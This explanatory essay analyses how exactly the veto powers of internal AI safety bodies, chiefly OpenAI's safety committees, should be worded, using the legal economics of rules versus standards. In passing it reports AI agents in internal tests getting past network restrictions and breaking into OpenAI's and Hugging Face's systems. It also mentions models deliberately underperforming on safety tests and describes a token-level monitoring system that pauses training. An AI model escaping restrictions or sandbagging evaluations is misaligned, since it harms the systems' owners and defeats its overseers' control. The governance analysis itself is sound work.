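# How precisely should the veto powers of internal AI safety bodies be defined?

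## What a release veto is and which parts of it can be precise

An internal AI safety body is a committee, board or officer that reviews the safety of an AI company's models from inside the company or the entity that controls it. Developers of the most capable models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safety body reviews the results. Some of these bodies can only give an opinion. Others hold a veto, which means they can stop or delay an action and management cannot overrule them on its own. The wording of a veto can be very exact, such as a test score above which the company may not release a model, or very open, such as a right to stop anything the body thinks too dangerous. People who agree that a company should have a veto can still disagree about how exact its wording should be.

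### Who sits on these bodies, and what they can do

Some safety bodies consist of employees, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test evidence and makes recommendations to management. Employees see the tests firsthand, but they also report, directly or indirectly, to the people whose launch they might delay.

Other bodies consist of directors, who outrank management but mostly have jobs elsewhere. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. In September 2026 the foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also advises the US government's AI testing centre, would join. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the safety policies of twelve companies, found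 board-level risk oversight in only three: OpenAI, the South Korean company Naver and, with a much lower grade, Anthropic.

A body can also stand outside the ordinary chain of command. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors to the company's board. According to the same evaluation, Anthropic consults the trust on changes to its safety policy and sends it the report on a model's safeguards before deployment. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, describes Meta's Oversight Board as making binding decisions, though about posts on Facebook and Instagram, not AI models.

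A safety body's title is a poor guide to its power. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that every AI company should state publicly who can stop a system, and they don't count recommending a stop or requesting a delay. A body could have any of at least four different powers.

The weakest is advice. Management must at most listen to it, and can then do as it likes. Advisers can still resign in public, which embarrasses the company, but a company that can tolerate the embarrassment can ignore their advice. Schuett and colleagues recount how nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, resigned publicly after the company announced plans for taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them.

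A right to delay is harder to classify. In September 2024 OpenAI gave its committee, along with the full board, authority to "delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". Everything hangs on who decides that the concerns have gone away. If the committee decides, the delay can last forever and amounts to a block. If management decides, the delay amounts to advice with a pause attached. Practice can blur the line further: Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay", words that would fit either a right or a plea. (By Kolter's account, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes, nobody pushed back.)

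A right to block has no time limit, so the release stays on hold until the body lifts its objection or someone with the power to override it does so. A right to reverse applies after management has decided, and its value depends on what the decision was. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), other people hold copies and a reversal achieves very little. As Rosenbacke and colleagues argue, control over decisions of that sort is real only if someone can exercise it beforehand.

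### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long distinguished rules, which are worded exactly, from standards, which are worded openly. A rule attaches a fixed result to facts that anyone can check. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which a driver doing 66 has broken whatever the weather. A standard for the same road would tell people to drive reasonably, and a police officer or a court would decide afterwards whether 66 was reasonable that day.

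In the economist's version of the distinction, a rule is a command that gets its content before people act, and a standard is one that gets its content afterwards (Kaplow 1997, *General Characteristics of Rules*). A rule might list the chemicals that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard would forbid releasing "hazardous" ones and leave a court to decide which those are. Kaplow treats this as a matter of degree, since a law can give a partial list or name the factors a court will weigh.

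Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, which people often confuse. A rule can be crude or extremely detailed. Tax codes draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what tax seemed appropriate. A one-line score limit and a four-hundred-page testing protocol are both rules, and a committee applying a broad standard may examine a model for an afternoon or for three months.

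Rules misfire in two directions. A rule is over-inclusive where it catches harmless cases, such as the driver doing 70 on an empty, dry, straight road at dawn. It is under-inclusive where it misses harmful ones, such as the driver doing 60 in thick fog. It is common to count both as defects of rules as such, but Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, ties the complaint to the separate question of detail. A more detailed rule, with a lower limit in fog and a higher one on empty roads, would misjudge fewer drivers. A standard can in principle get both drivers right, though only if whoever applies it has the facts, the time and decent judgement. (Which form costs less overall is a question for the economics.)

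All of this concerns public law, but Kaplow says the reasoning about detail also applies to contracts and to the internal organisation of firms. Unlike a court, which usually judges conduct after the harm, a release committee judges before it. The committee therefore decides what a standard in a veto requires when it meets, and by then the company may already have spent a year building the model.

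Here are two versions of a veto clause. Both are inventions for the sake of illustration, and no company uses either.

> **Threshold wording:** The committee must block the release of a model that completes more than 60% of a named set of hacking tasks unaided.

> **Judgement wording:** The committee may block any release that it judges to pose an unacceptable risk of severe harm.

The threshold wording is a rule and has both defects. It would block the release of a model that completes 70% of the tasks, even if the company planned to give it only to a dozen vetted security firms that would use it to repair software. It would also allow the release of a model that completes 40% of the tasks but is very good at persuading people to hand over their passwords. Under the judgement wording, the committee could get both cases right or both wrong, and nobody outside it can predict which.

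The two clauses also differ in that the threshold clause uses "must" and the other uses "may". This difference is separate from precision, because a drafter could also write that the committee *may* block above 60%, or that it *must* block whatever it judges unacceptable. So if a threshold forces a timid committee to act, it does so partly because the clause uses "must".

How precise a veto is in practice also depends on what people expect the committee to do. Kaplow argues that a standard works like a rule if everyone knows beforehand which study the court will rely on. Similarly, a committee whose veto is worded as a matter of judgement, but which has followed the same published test at every launch for two years, is in practice applying a threshold.

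### The five parts of a veto

The sample clauses mostly specify one part of a veto, the finding that triggers it, and leave the rest nearly undefined. A complete clause has at least five parts, and a drafter can write each as a rule or as a standard. The wordings in the table are also invented.

| Part | What it settles | As a rule | As a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, actions and kinds of harm the power covers | "Public release of any model on the attached list" | "Significant uses of advanced models" |
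| Trigger | The finding that permits or obliges the body to act | "A score above 60% on the named tasks" | "An unacceptable risk of severe harm" |
| Burden of proof | Who must show what, and how surely | "Release waits until two outside teams each report a score below 60%" | "The company must satisfy the committee that the model is safe enough" |
| Remedy | What the body may order, and for how long | "A hold of 30 days, renewable once" | "Any measure proportionate to the risk" |
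| Override and amendment | Who can reverse the decision or rewrite the clause | "A two-thirds vote of the full board, published within a week" | "The board may depart from the decision in exceptional circumstances" |

"How precise should the veto be?" is therefore five questions, and their answers can differ. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that, in government regulation of AI, rules and principles lie on a spectrum, and the right point on it can differ between requirements and change over time.

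The scope of a veto is easy to overlook because a single noun often sets it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, comes close to a rule by concentrating on a short list of "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In an interview that Fortune (2025) carried, Kolter described the Safety and Security Committee's remit much more broadly, as covering "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The article's examples range from weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot whose poor design damages people's mental health.

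Defining "release" also means choosing whether it includes internal use, because companies use their newest models internally first, sometimes for months. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. They propose a separate board to oversee internal use. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of this involved releasing anything, so a veto over release alone would not have applied.

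A trigger can be a rule, or at least rule-like, without being a number. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In plain terms, the threshold describes a model that can discover new security holes and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems, with nobody steering each step. OpenAI fixed that description in advance, which makes it more rule-like than "unacceptable risk", but someone has to decide how many systems are "many" and how good a defence counts as "well-protected". Even the 60% clause requires judgement, since "unaided" could mean several things. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, rules do not remove discretion but "relocate it", into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger.

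The burden of proof can decide a case by itself. Say the named set has 100 tasks and a model completes 58. Read literally, the 60% threshold lets the release go ahead. But the committee presumably cares about how the model would do on hacking tasks in general, and these 100 are only a sample. The standard error of the score is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the usual 95% range runs from roughly 48% to 68%. The committee therefore can't show that the model is above the threshold, and the company can't show that it is below. With the same score and the same threshold, the release goes ahead if the burden of proof is on the committee and is blocked if it is on the company.

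The main choices about remedies are how much the body can order short of a full stop and how long an order lasts. A committee that can only approve or block a release may hesitate to block one over a problem that two weeks of extra filtering would fix. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about an outside supervisor, suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, and a fast right of appeal. Both rules apply to the order itself, so they would work equally well whether its trigger was precise or vague.

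Override and amendment belong together because either can undo a veto. Suppose only the board can reverse the committee, by a published vote, but management can edit the list of hacking tasks. A manager who wants to launch a model scoring 65% could avoid that vote, and attract less attention, by replacing a few of the tasks the model passes or raising the limit to 70%. Even an exact threshold doesn't bind anyone if the company can rewrite it the week before a launch. The judgement wording is less exposed to this because it has no number to edit, although whoever appoints the committee can change its judgement by changing its members.

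### Precision and strength

The precision of a veto clause is how much an informed reader could predict before the committee meets, while its strength concerns what happens once the committee has said no. An exact clause can be weak, which the sample wordings make easy to miss because the exact one also contains the word "must". If its threshold were changed from 60% to 99%, it would be just as precise but close to useless. Rosenbacke and colleagues list this as one of the ways a supervisor's power can fail, where the authority to stop exists on paper but its triggers are written so that it never binds.

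A strong power can also have a loosely defined scope. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or a halt to its release, which is about as strong as an internal power gets. The scope of that power depends on what "safety and security" means, and Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets those words.

The two properties are separable, but they interact, and a strong power seems most likely to lose force where its scope is vague. A committee may have an undisputed right to stop unsafe decisions and still lose the argument over whether a particular decision is about safety at all. Not For Private Gain asks, for instance, whether the committee had any say over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The answer may be in the contractual language that defines the committee's rights, which OpenAI has not published.

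## What the leading labs' documents say

Most AI companies' published safety policies leave the decision to release a model with management. Some describe in detail the dangers management should look for, and some mention a committee, but few give anyone a power that management can't override.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) is the broadest comparison. It scores the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Total scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 52%. The evaluation also finds that most commitments to pause use discretionary language, so the company promises to stop only if it judges that it should. The scores measure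 only the documents, and a company with a vague policy may still be careful in practice.

### Companies where management decides

Other large developers' 2025 policies mostly fit this pattern. Microsoft's February 2025 policy gave the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, the final say over deploying a model with dangerous capabilities. Meta's policy from the same month let a leadership team approve a release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. Neither policy gave a separate body the right to stop those executives.

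Google DeepMind came closer to a committee veto. Under its February 2025 policy, once a model reached one of the company's capability thresholds, general release had to wait until a governance body accepted the safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. Google named several internal councils as examples of such a body but didn't commit to any of them, so the power was fairly strong on paper but had no defined holder.

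xAI did roughly the opposite. In August 2025 it published some of the most exact triggers of any developer: its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted queries, and should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. But it gave no independent committee the power to enforce them. The company that wanted the release would also run the test and decide what to do about a bad score.

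Through 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approved changes to the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had some influence through the directors it elects, but the policy gave it no way to stop a particular model. Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026. Companies revise these documents often, so all five 2025 texts are better evidence of how developers have tended to divide the decision than of the current terms.

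### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has two layers of control, each with a separate legal basis. Its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, governs the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and management. The powers of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are based on agreements with two state governments.

The framework may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says only that the company "will evolve" the framework, and gives no date. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The April 2025 version still appears to be the operative one, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026),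 from November, sorts the model's abilities into that version's categories and danger levels.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test the model and write reports, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and management decides whether to release the model.

OpenAI defines the framework's scope fairly exactly. It covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any change to an existing model, such as publishing the weights, that makes earlier safety reports outdated. They also include agents used only by OpenAI's staff, if they substantially advance the frontier. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides, and this is one of the few questions on which it has the last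 word.

OpenAI's framework covers a narrower range of harms than the phrase "severe risks" might suggest. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and moved it to other policies. A model that was very good at persuading people to reveal their passwords would therefore come under the framework only if OpenAI counted that skill towards a category it does track, such as cybersecurity.

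Requiring a danger to be measurable makes sense if the aim is a workable trigger, but a danger can then stay off the tracked list because nobody has yet worked out how to test for it. OpenAI lists some of these dangers separately as "Research Categories", including a model's ability to underperform deliberately on safety tests. For that ability, OpenAI suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

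#### Two triggers, one inside the other

OpenAI describes up to two danger levels for each tracked category. A High model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model opens a new route with no ready precedent. Some of the descriptions use numbers, so that a model can reach Critical for self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping that up for several months. Others depend on adjectives, as in biology, where a model reaches High if it gives "meaningful" help to a person with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat.

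Every covered model goes through automated evaluations. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a danger level. Staff report the results to the SAG, which can find that the model has reached that level, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation. That investigation might involve laboratory studies or human experts attacking the system.

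A score above the indicative threshold doesn't determine the finding by itself, because the finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In the terms of the sample clauses, OpenAI has a list of hacking tasks and something like a 60% threshold, but the committee uses the threshold only to decide where to look harder.

Crossing a danger level doesn't by itself bar a release. For a model at the High level, the SAG also judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It relies on a second report, which describes how the harm could come about, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. OpenAI asks its staff to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard but sets no overall number for how much remaining risk is too much. Whether a release is held up therefore depends on the "sufficiently minimize" standard,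 and the more exact descriptions of capability mostly determine when OpenAI has to apply it.

#### Who has to show what

The burden of proof initially falls on the case for release. Before the SAG recommends a release, it has to find that it is confident in the safeguards. If it isn't, it can ask for more testing or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI was also cautious about capability when it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Astra model. It tightened security at once, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had reached that level. A company that must rule out the higher level bears the burden of proof, so an ambiguous score, like the 58 out of 100 in the earlier example, counts against release.

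Under OpenAI's framework, management may accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards, even against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI doesn't say how large that risk may be, or what management would have to show to overrule the SAG.

A further clause lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anyone can check whether OpenAI made the announcement, but its judgement about the risk of its own change is much harder to check.

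#### What the group can order

The SAG can't order anything about a release, but it can recommend a wide range of measures, not just a yes or no. OpenAI asks it to make them "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which somewhat discourages the most drastic option. The framework sets no fixed length for a delay and no deadline for management to respond.

The instruction at the Critical level is much firmer. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This reads like a rule, and Astra was its first test. On 7 August the company paused the internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements, and let the rest continue. OpenAI says that by 18 August it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks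 on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached this level and didn't. The campaign believes OpenAI was improvising safeguards under pressure that the framework was supposed to provide in advance. It adds that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

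On a strict reading of its own rule, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had a written Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that in early August it had found only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and that by the time it was sure, it had specified the safeguards. The wording supports either reading, because the company that must halt also decides when it has "specified" enough to carry on. OpenAI's failure to update the framework first, as it had promised, is harder to defend, because it left no published standard to compare the safeguards with.

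#### Who can overrule whom

In Appendix B of the framework, OpenAI writes that management can decide without the SAG's participation, and that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The SAG therefore could not delay a launch by refusing to finish its review. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to release.

Management also appoints the SAG's members, for renewable one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The group's official view can therefore be that of one person whom management chose. The SAG still has some influence, because an executive who overrules a written warning from the company's own experts takes a personal risk, and employees can ask for a summary of what the group recommended, with some exceptions for sensitive material. But OpenAI's list of what it will publish about a release includes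 its tests and its reasons for going ahead, not the SAG's recommendation, so outsiders might never learn that management had overruled the group.

Amendments follow the same process. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and management decides. The people the framework is meant to restrain can therefore rewrite it, subject to the board. OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year and updating it if necessary.

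The board sits above management and "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". In the April 2025 text, the SSC can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, but the power to reverse decisions belongs to the board as a whole.

#### A 30-minute rule for training

OpenAI's most exact stopping rule is outside the framework. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for internal work. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each token it produces (roughly, each word or piece of a word) and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can determine conclusively within 30 minutes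 that the alarm is false.

This short procedure settles most of what the framework leaves open. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol, plus all other use of Astra with tools. A specific kind of alert triggers a pause, and doubt counts in favour of stopping. OpenAI hasn't stated who may restart the activity, or whether a senior manager could tell the teams to let it run, and the wording "expected to" is weaker than "must". Still, the procedure shows that the company will write an exact rule for stopping work when the decision is frequent, urgent and fairly easy to reverse, as with pausing a training job for an afternoon, which is far less disruptive than cancelling a launch.

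### The Safety and Security Committee's legal basis

The SSC's powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions, which California recorded in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement of no objection. These are commitments to public officials, so management can't simply edit them as it can the Preparedness Framework.

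Not For Private Gain quotes the main provisions, which make the committee responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the corporation and the affiliates it controls as they develop and deploy models. The committee may require measures to reduce risk, up to and including halting a release. The campaign also describes a contractual right to approve the company's actions "relating to safety and security".

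If the committee doesn't act in time, a release goes ahead under a right to halt but waits under a right to approve. With an approval right, part-time directors who haven't finished reading the file therefore delay the release. Kolter testified about requests for information before the committee's "final review", which suggests that major releases do wait for that review. Whether they have to wait depends on the unpublished contract.

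The SSC's authority is also uneven. It oversees development, which should include the kind of internal testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But the only drastic remedy named in the campaign's summary is halting a *release*. The committee's power to require other measures or its approval right might also let it stop a training run, depending on the wording.

The agreements also require the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, and ignore shareholders' financial interests, when they decide "in respect of safety and security issues". A narrow reading of "safety and security" would therefore both shrink the committee's power and let the directors weigh profit in more of their decisions. The company has an obvious commercial interest in that reading, which is a good reason to want the definition made public.

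As of September 2026 it hadn't been released. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI also hadn't released the nonprofit board's Unanimous Written Consent, the resolution that details the scope of the committee's authority. The resolution may define that authority precisely, and the committee may know exactly what it can do. But until the resolution is published, outsiders, including the public the foundation is supposed to serve, can't tell whether the mandate is exact or vague.

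The agreements are more specific about the committee's chair, who may sit only on the foundation's board and has a right to observe the corporation's meetings. In September every other foundation director also sat on the corporation's board, so most of the people who could vote to stop a launch were also directors of the company planning it. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to add at least one more director who serves only the foundation.

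It is unclear who could reverse the SSC's decisions. The campaign's provision-by-provision review of the agreements lists no way to overrule the committee. Since it is a committee of the foundation's board, the board could presumably change its membership to get a different decision, though this would be slower than overruling it. The campaign also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing, which suggests that the public terms don't settle how those rights can change.

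OpenAI hasn't updated its own policy to match the agreements. The Preparedness Framework still describes the SSC as a committee of a single OpenAI board and omits its power to halt a release. In May 2026, seven months after the restructuring, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who decides. If the texts conflict, the agreements presumably prevail over a company policy. But an employee who checked the Preparedness Framework to see whether the committee can stop a launch would get the wrong answer.

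### OpenAI's wording, part by part

OpenAI's framework is most precise about who can overrule the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a stronger power, but its public terms leave several parts of that power undefined.

| Part | SAG and management (Preparedness Framework, April 2025) | SSC (public terms of the October 2025 agreements) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mostly a rule: three tracked categories and a list of covered deployments, with the SAG settling doubtful cases | Standard: "safety and security", with no published definition |
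| Trigger | Standard, with rule-like parts: danger levels written in advance, then a judgement on whether safeguards are sufficient | Unstated |
| Burden of proof | Standard: the SAG must be confident before it recommends release, but management may accept the remaining risk | Unstated: it depends partly on the unpublished approval right |
| Remedy | Standard for most cases: any targeted measure the SAG recommends. Rule-like at the Critical level: halt development until safeguards are specified | Standard: any measure to reduce risk, up to halting a release |
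| Override and amendment | Rule: the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board may reverse; amendments follow the same route | Unstated |

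## What the economics of rules and standards predicts

OpenAI has an exact rule for pausing a training job and a much looser standard for releasing a model. Economists who study legal drafting would probably expect this difference. They argue that a rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply, so rules are more worthwhile for questions that come up often and in much the same form. Alarms during training fit that description better than model releases do.

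### Kaplow's model

The economic account of rules and standards owes most to Kaplow's 1992 article. A legislature works out once what a rule requires, while courts have to work out what a standard requires again and again. Anyone who wants to know beforehand what a standard requires of them has to pay a lawyer to guess how the court will rule.

In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, Eric Posner works through the model one case at a time. In the simplest case, nobody looks up the law, whether it is a rule or a standard. The legislature then compares the one-off cost of writing a rule with the cost of judging each accident times the number of accidents it expects. If accidents are rare and courts are good at judging them, it should leave the matter to the courts.

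In the next case, everyone takes legal advice whether the law is a rule or a standard. Advice about a standard costs more because a lawyer has to study past judgments and predict the next one, so the higher fees that everyone pays are a disadvantage of the standard.

In the third case, people look up the rule because that is easy, but don't bother with the standard. The rule then leads them to take better precautions, so fewer accidents happen, and the rule may be worth making even if it saves nothing on lawyers and judges. Real populations are a mixture of all these people, so whether a rule is worth making depends on how many there are of each.

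The team building the model is an AI company's closest equivalent to the driver or the factory owner. A year before launch, that team would like to know what the safety committee will require. It can plan the safeguards early if the veto has a written threshold, but has to guess if the veto depends on the committee's judgement.

Kaplow's distinction between how detailed a law is and when its content is decided also matters here, because extra detail adds more work to a rule than to a standard, at least when cases are few. Suppose a committee would consider four things before a launch: how well the model hacks, how good the safeguards are, who will get access and how easily the company could withdraw the model. If each has three possible levels, the company has to settle 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations in advance to write an equally detailed rule. If it releases six models while the rule is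 in force, it will use at most six of them. Under a standard, the committee only has to consider the combinations that occur.

### A break-even calculation

For a release committee the simplest version of the model comes down to one fraction:

> n* = (extra cost of writing the rule) / (saving per decision, including the cost of errors)

Here n* is the number of decisions at which the two forms cost the same. Beyond that number the rule is cheaper.

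The following figures are invented. A company needs 400 hours of staff time to write and test a threshold, and 40 hours to agree on a judgement clause. Applying the threshold takes 20 hours per release, while a full review under the judgement clause takes 80. The threshold takes 360 more hours to write and test but saves 60 hours per release, so the two options take equal time at n* = 360/60 = 6 releases.

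| Releases | Total hours with the threshold | Total hours with the judgement clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 120 |
| 4 | 480 | 360 |
| 6 | 520 | 520 |
| 10 | 600 | 840 |

If new models make the threshold obsolete after four releases, it never reaches six releases, and the company has wasted 120 hours. This is a worry for hacking tests because tasks that separate dangerous models from harmless ones today may be trivial for every model next year.

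A threshold that becomes obsolete may still be worth writing, because the company may be able to revise it instead of starting again from nothing. Over four releases the threshold saves 4 × 60 = 240 hours of review, so any revision that takes less time than that is worth making. If each revision takes 150 hours, the company is still 30 hours behind after eight releases but 60 hours ahead after twelve. The time it takes to revise a threshold can therefore matter more than the time it takes to write the first one.

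All of this leaves out mistakes. Suppose the company releases ten models under the threshold and saves 240 hours overall, but one of the ten is dangerous in a way the hacking tasks missed. If cleaning up after that one wrong clearance takes the equivalent of 12,000 hours, or about six people working for a year, that is fifty times what the rule saved.

It would be unfair to charge all of this to the rule, since a committee using its judgement might have cleared the same model. What belongs in the formula is the difference in the chance of error. If the threshold makes a wrong clearance half a percentage point more likely per release, the expected extra cost is 0.005 × 12,000 = 60 hours. That cancels the saving exactly, and the rule never pays for itself. But if the threshold makes a wrong clearance half a point *less* likely, perhaps because a tired committee would have waved the model through,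 the saving doubles to 120 hours and n* falls to 3. (Wrongly blocking a harmless model is also an error, and its cost goes into the same sum.)

The staff hours that a rule saves are negligible next to harms of the size that the labs worry about. At $200 an hour, the 60 hours are worth $12,000. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, a rule that raised its chance by about one in eight million per release would add enough expected loss to cancel that saving.

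Kaplow's argument from frequency is therefore much weaker for release vetoes than for speed limits or parking. It is still a decent guide to small, frequent decisions. For a major launch, the choice of wording depends almost entirely on which version leads to fewer bad mistakes, and that number is an input to the formula, not a result of it.

Eric Posner makes a more general version of this complaint. To choose between a rule and a standard, a legislature needs to know the probability of accidents, the harm they do, the cost of advice and so on. If it holds hearings to learn all this, it also learns enough to write the rule, and leaving the work to a court would be a waste. If it holds narrower hearings, it first has to decide whether those are worth holding, which raises the same kind of problem again, and so on without end.

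Posner accepts that a model can be useful just by drawing attention to the right variables, but doubts that lawmakers choose this way. They mostly imitate earlier laws. The regress seems especially problematic for a release committee, because to know how often a 60% threshold would clear a dangerous model, the company would have to know which models are dangerous, and then it would hardly need the threshold.

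### Diver's three tests of a precise rule

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) gives a better idea of where the mistakes come from by splitting precision into three qualities. A rule is *transparent* if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone concerned accepts. It is *accessible* if people can apply it to a real case without too much trouble. It is *congruent* if following it leads to the result its author wanted.

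The running example is the retirement of airline pilots. A policymaker wants pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of their accidents exceeds the cost of replacing them. One possible rule grounds every pilot at sixty. A second grounds any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". A third consists of tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors.

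The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many safe pilots and lets some dangerous younger ones fly. The ban on unreasonable risk seems to fit the purpose, but people will disagree about what is unreasonable. The tables might be both clear and accurate, but they would be very hard to use.

Mixing the three doesn't get rid of the problem. Suppose the policymaker keeps the age limit but exempts pilots who are "reasonably healthy". That exemption is vague again. Diver's mock alternative, "able to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes", is perfectly clear but has little to do with flying. Similarly, adding a list of factors to the unreasonable-risk version is of limited help unless the list also gives their weights.

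The 60% threshold in the sample clauses corresponds roughly to the age limit, and "unacceptable risk" corresponds roughly to the ban on unreasonable risk. Diver warns against judging such wordings by how they look on paper, and suggests testing them by asking a sample of people to apply the rule to hypothetical cases. How often they agree with one another measures the rule's transparency, how often they agree with the rule's author measures its congruence, and how long they take measures its accessibility.

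Diver considers these measures expensive and imperfect, but they would cost a safety committee little. A company could give each member the same ten invented model reports and ask for separate verdicts. If the members split three to two on half of them, the clause is unclear even to the people who apply it.

Diver then sorts the costs of a rule into four groups, adapted from Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). These are costs related to compliance, including what people spend on evasion; the harm from catching the wrong cases or missing the right ones; the cost of making the rule; and the cost of applying it.

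Both sides of the argument about vetoes tend to miss that making a rule more precise may just replace one kind of error with another. A vague rule can go wrong because the official applying it misunderstands its purpose, while an exact rule can go wrong because its author drew the line in the wrong place. Someone who objects that a hacking score will misclassify some models still has to show that a committee would misclassify fewer.

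Part of the work of making a rule is agreeing on it. Diver expects groups with many members and divergent values to prefer open wording, particularly if fewer people will fill in the details later. This may partly explain why the public terms of OpenAI's 2025 agreements use "safety and security" without defining it. The company and two attorneys general had to agree on the wording, and a list of covered harms would have given them much more to argue about. The incentive to avoid such a list is clear, but its effect on the negotiations is a guess.

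#### Where a release veto fits

Diver doesn't think one degree of precision suits every rule, and the article's comparisons mostly suggest fairly open wording for a release veto. Licensing rules, for example, tend to be vaguer than outright prohibitions. A licensing official has to predict how something large and complicated will turn out, and simple tests are bad at predicting that. Licensing decisions are also fairly rare, so it matters less if each one is slow. Release decisions share all of these features.

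Diver expects sensible policymakers to choose either highly flexible or highly intricate formulas where mistakes are very harmful. So the high stakes of a launch count against a crude threshold, but they don't by themselves favour a committee's judgement over a long, detailed rule.

Large caseloads have the opposite effect. Of four federal agencies whose penalties Diver studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the most cases and the most transparent penalty standard. Diver also expects exact rules for offences that are easy to conceal, such as transporting hazardous chemicals unsafely. Using a model inside the company is easier to hide than a public launch, which is some reason to word a veto over internal use more exactly than a veto over release.

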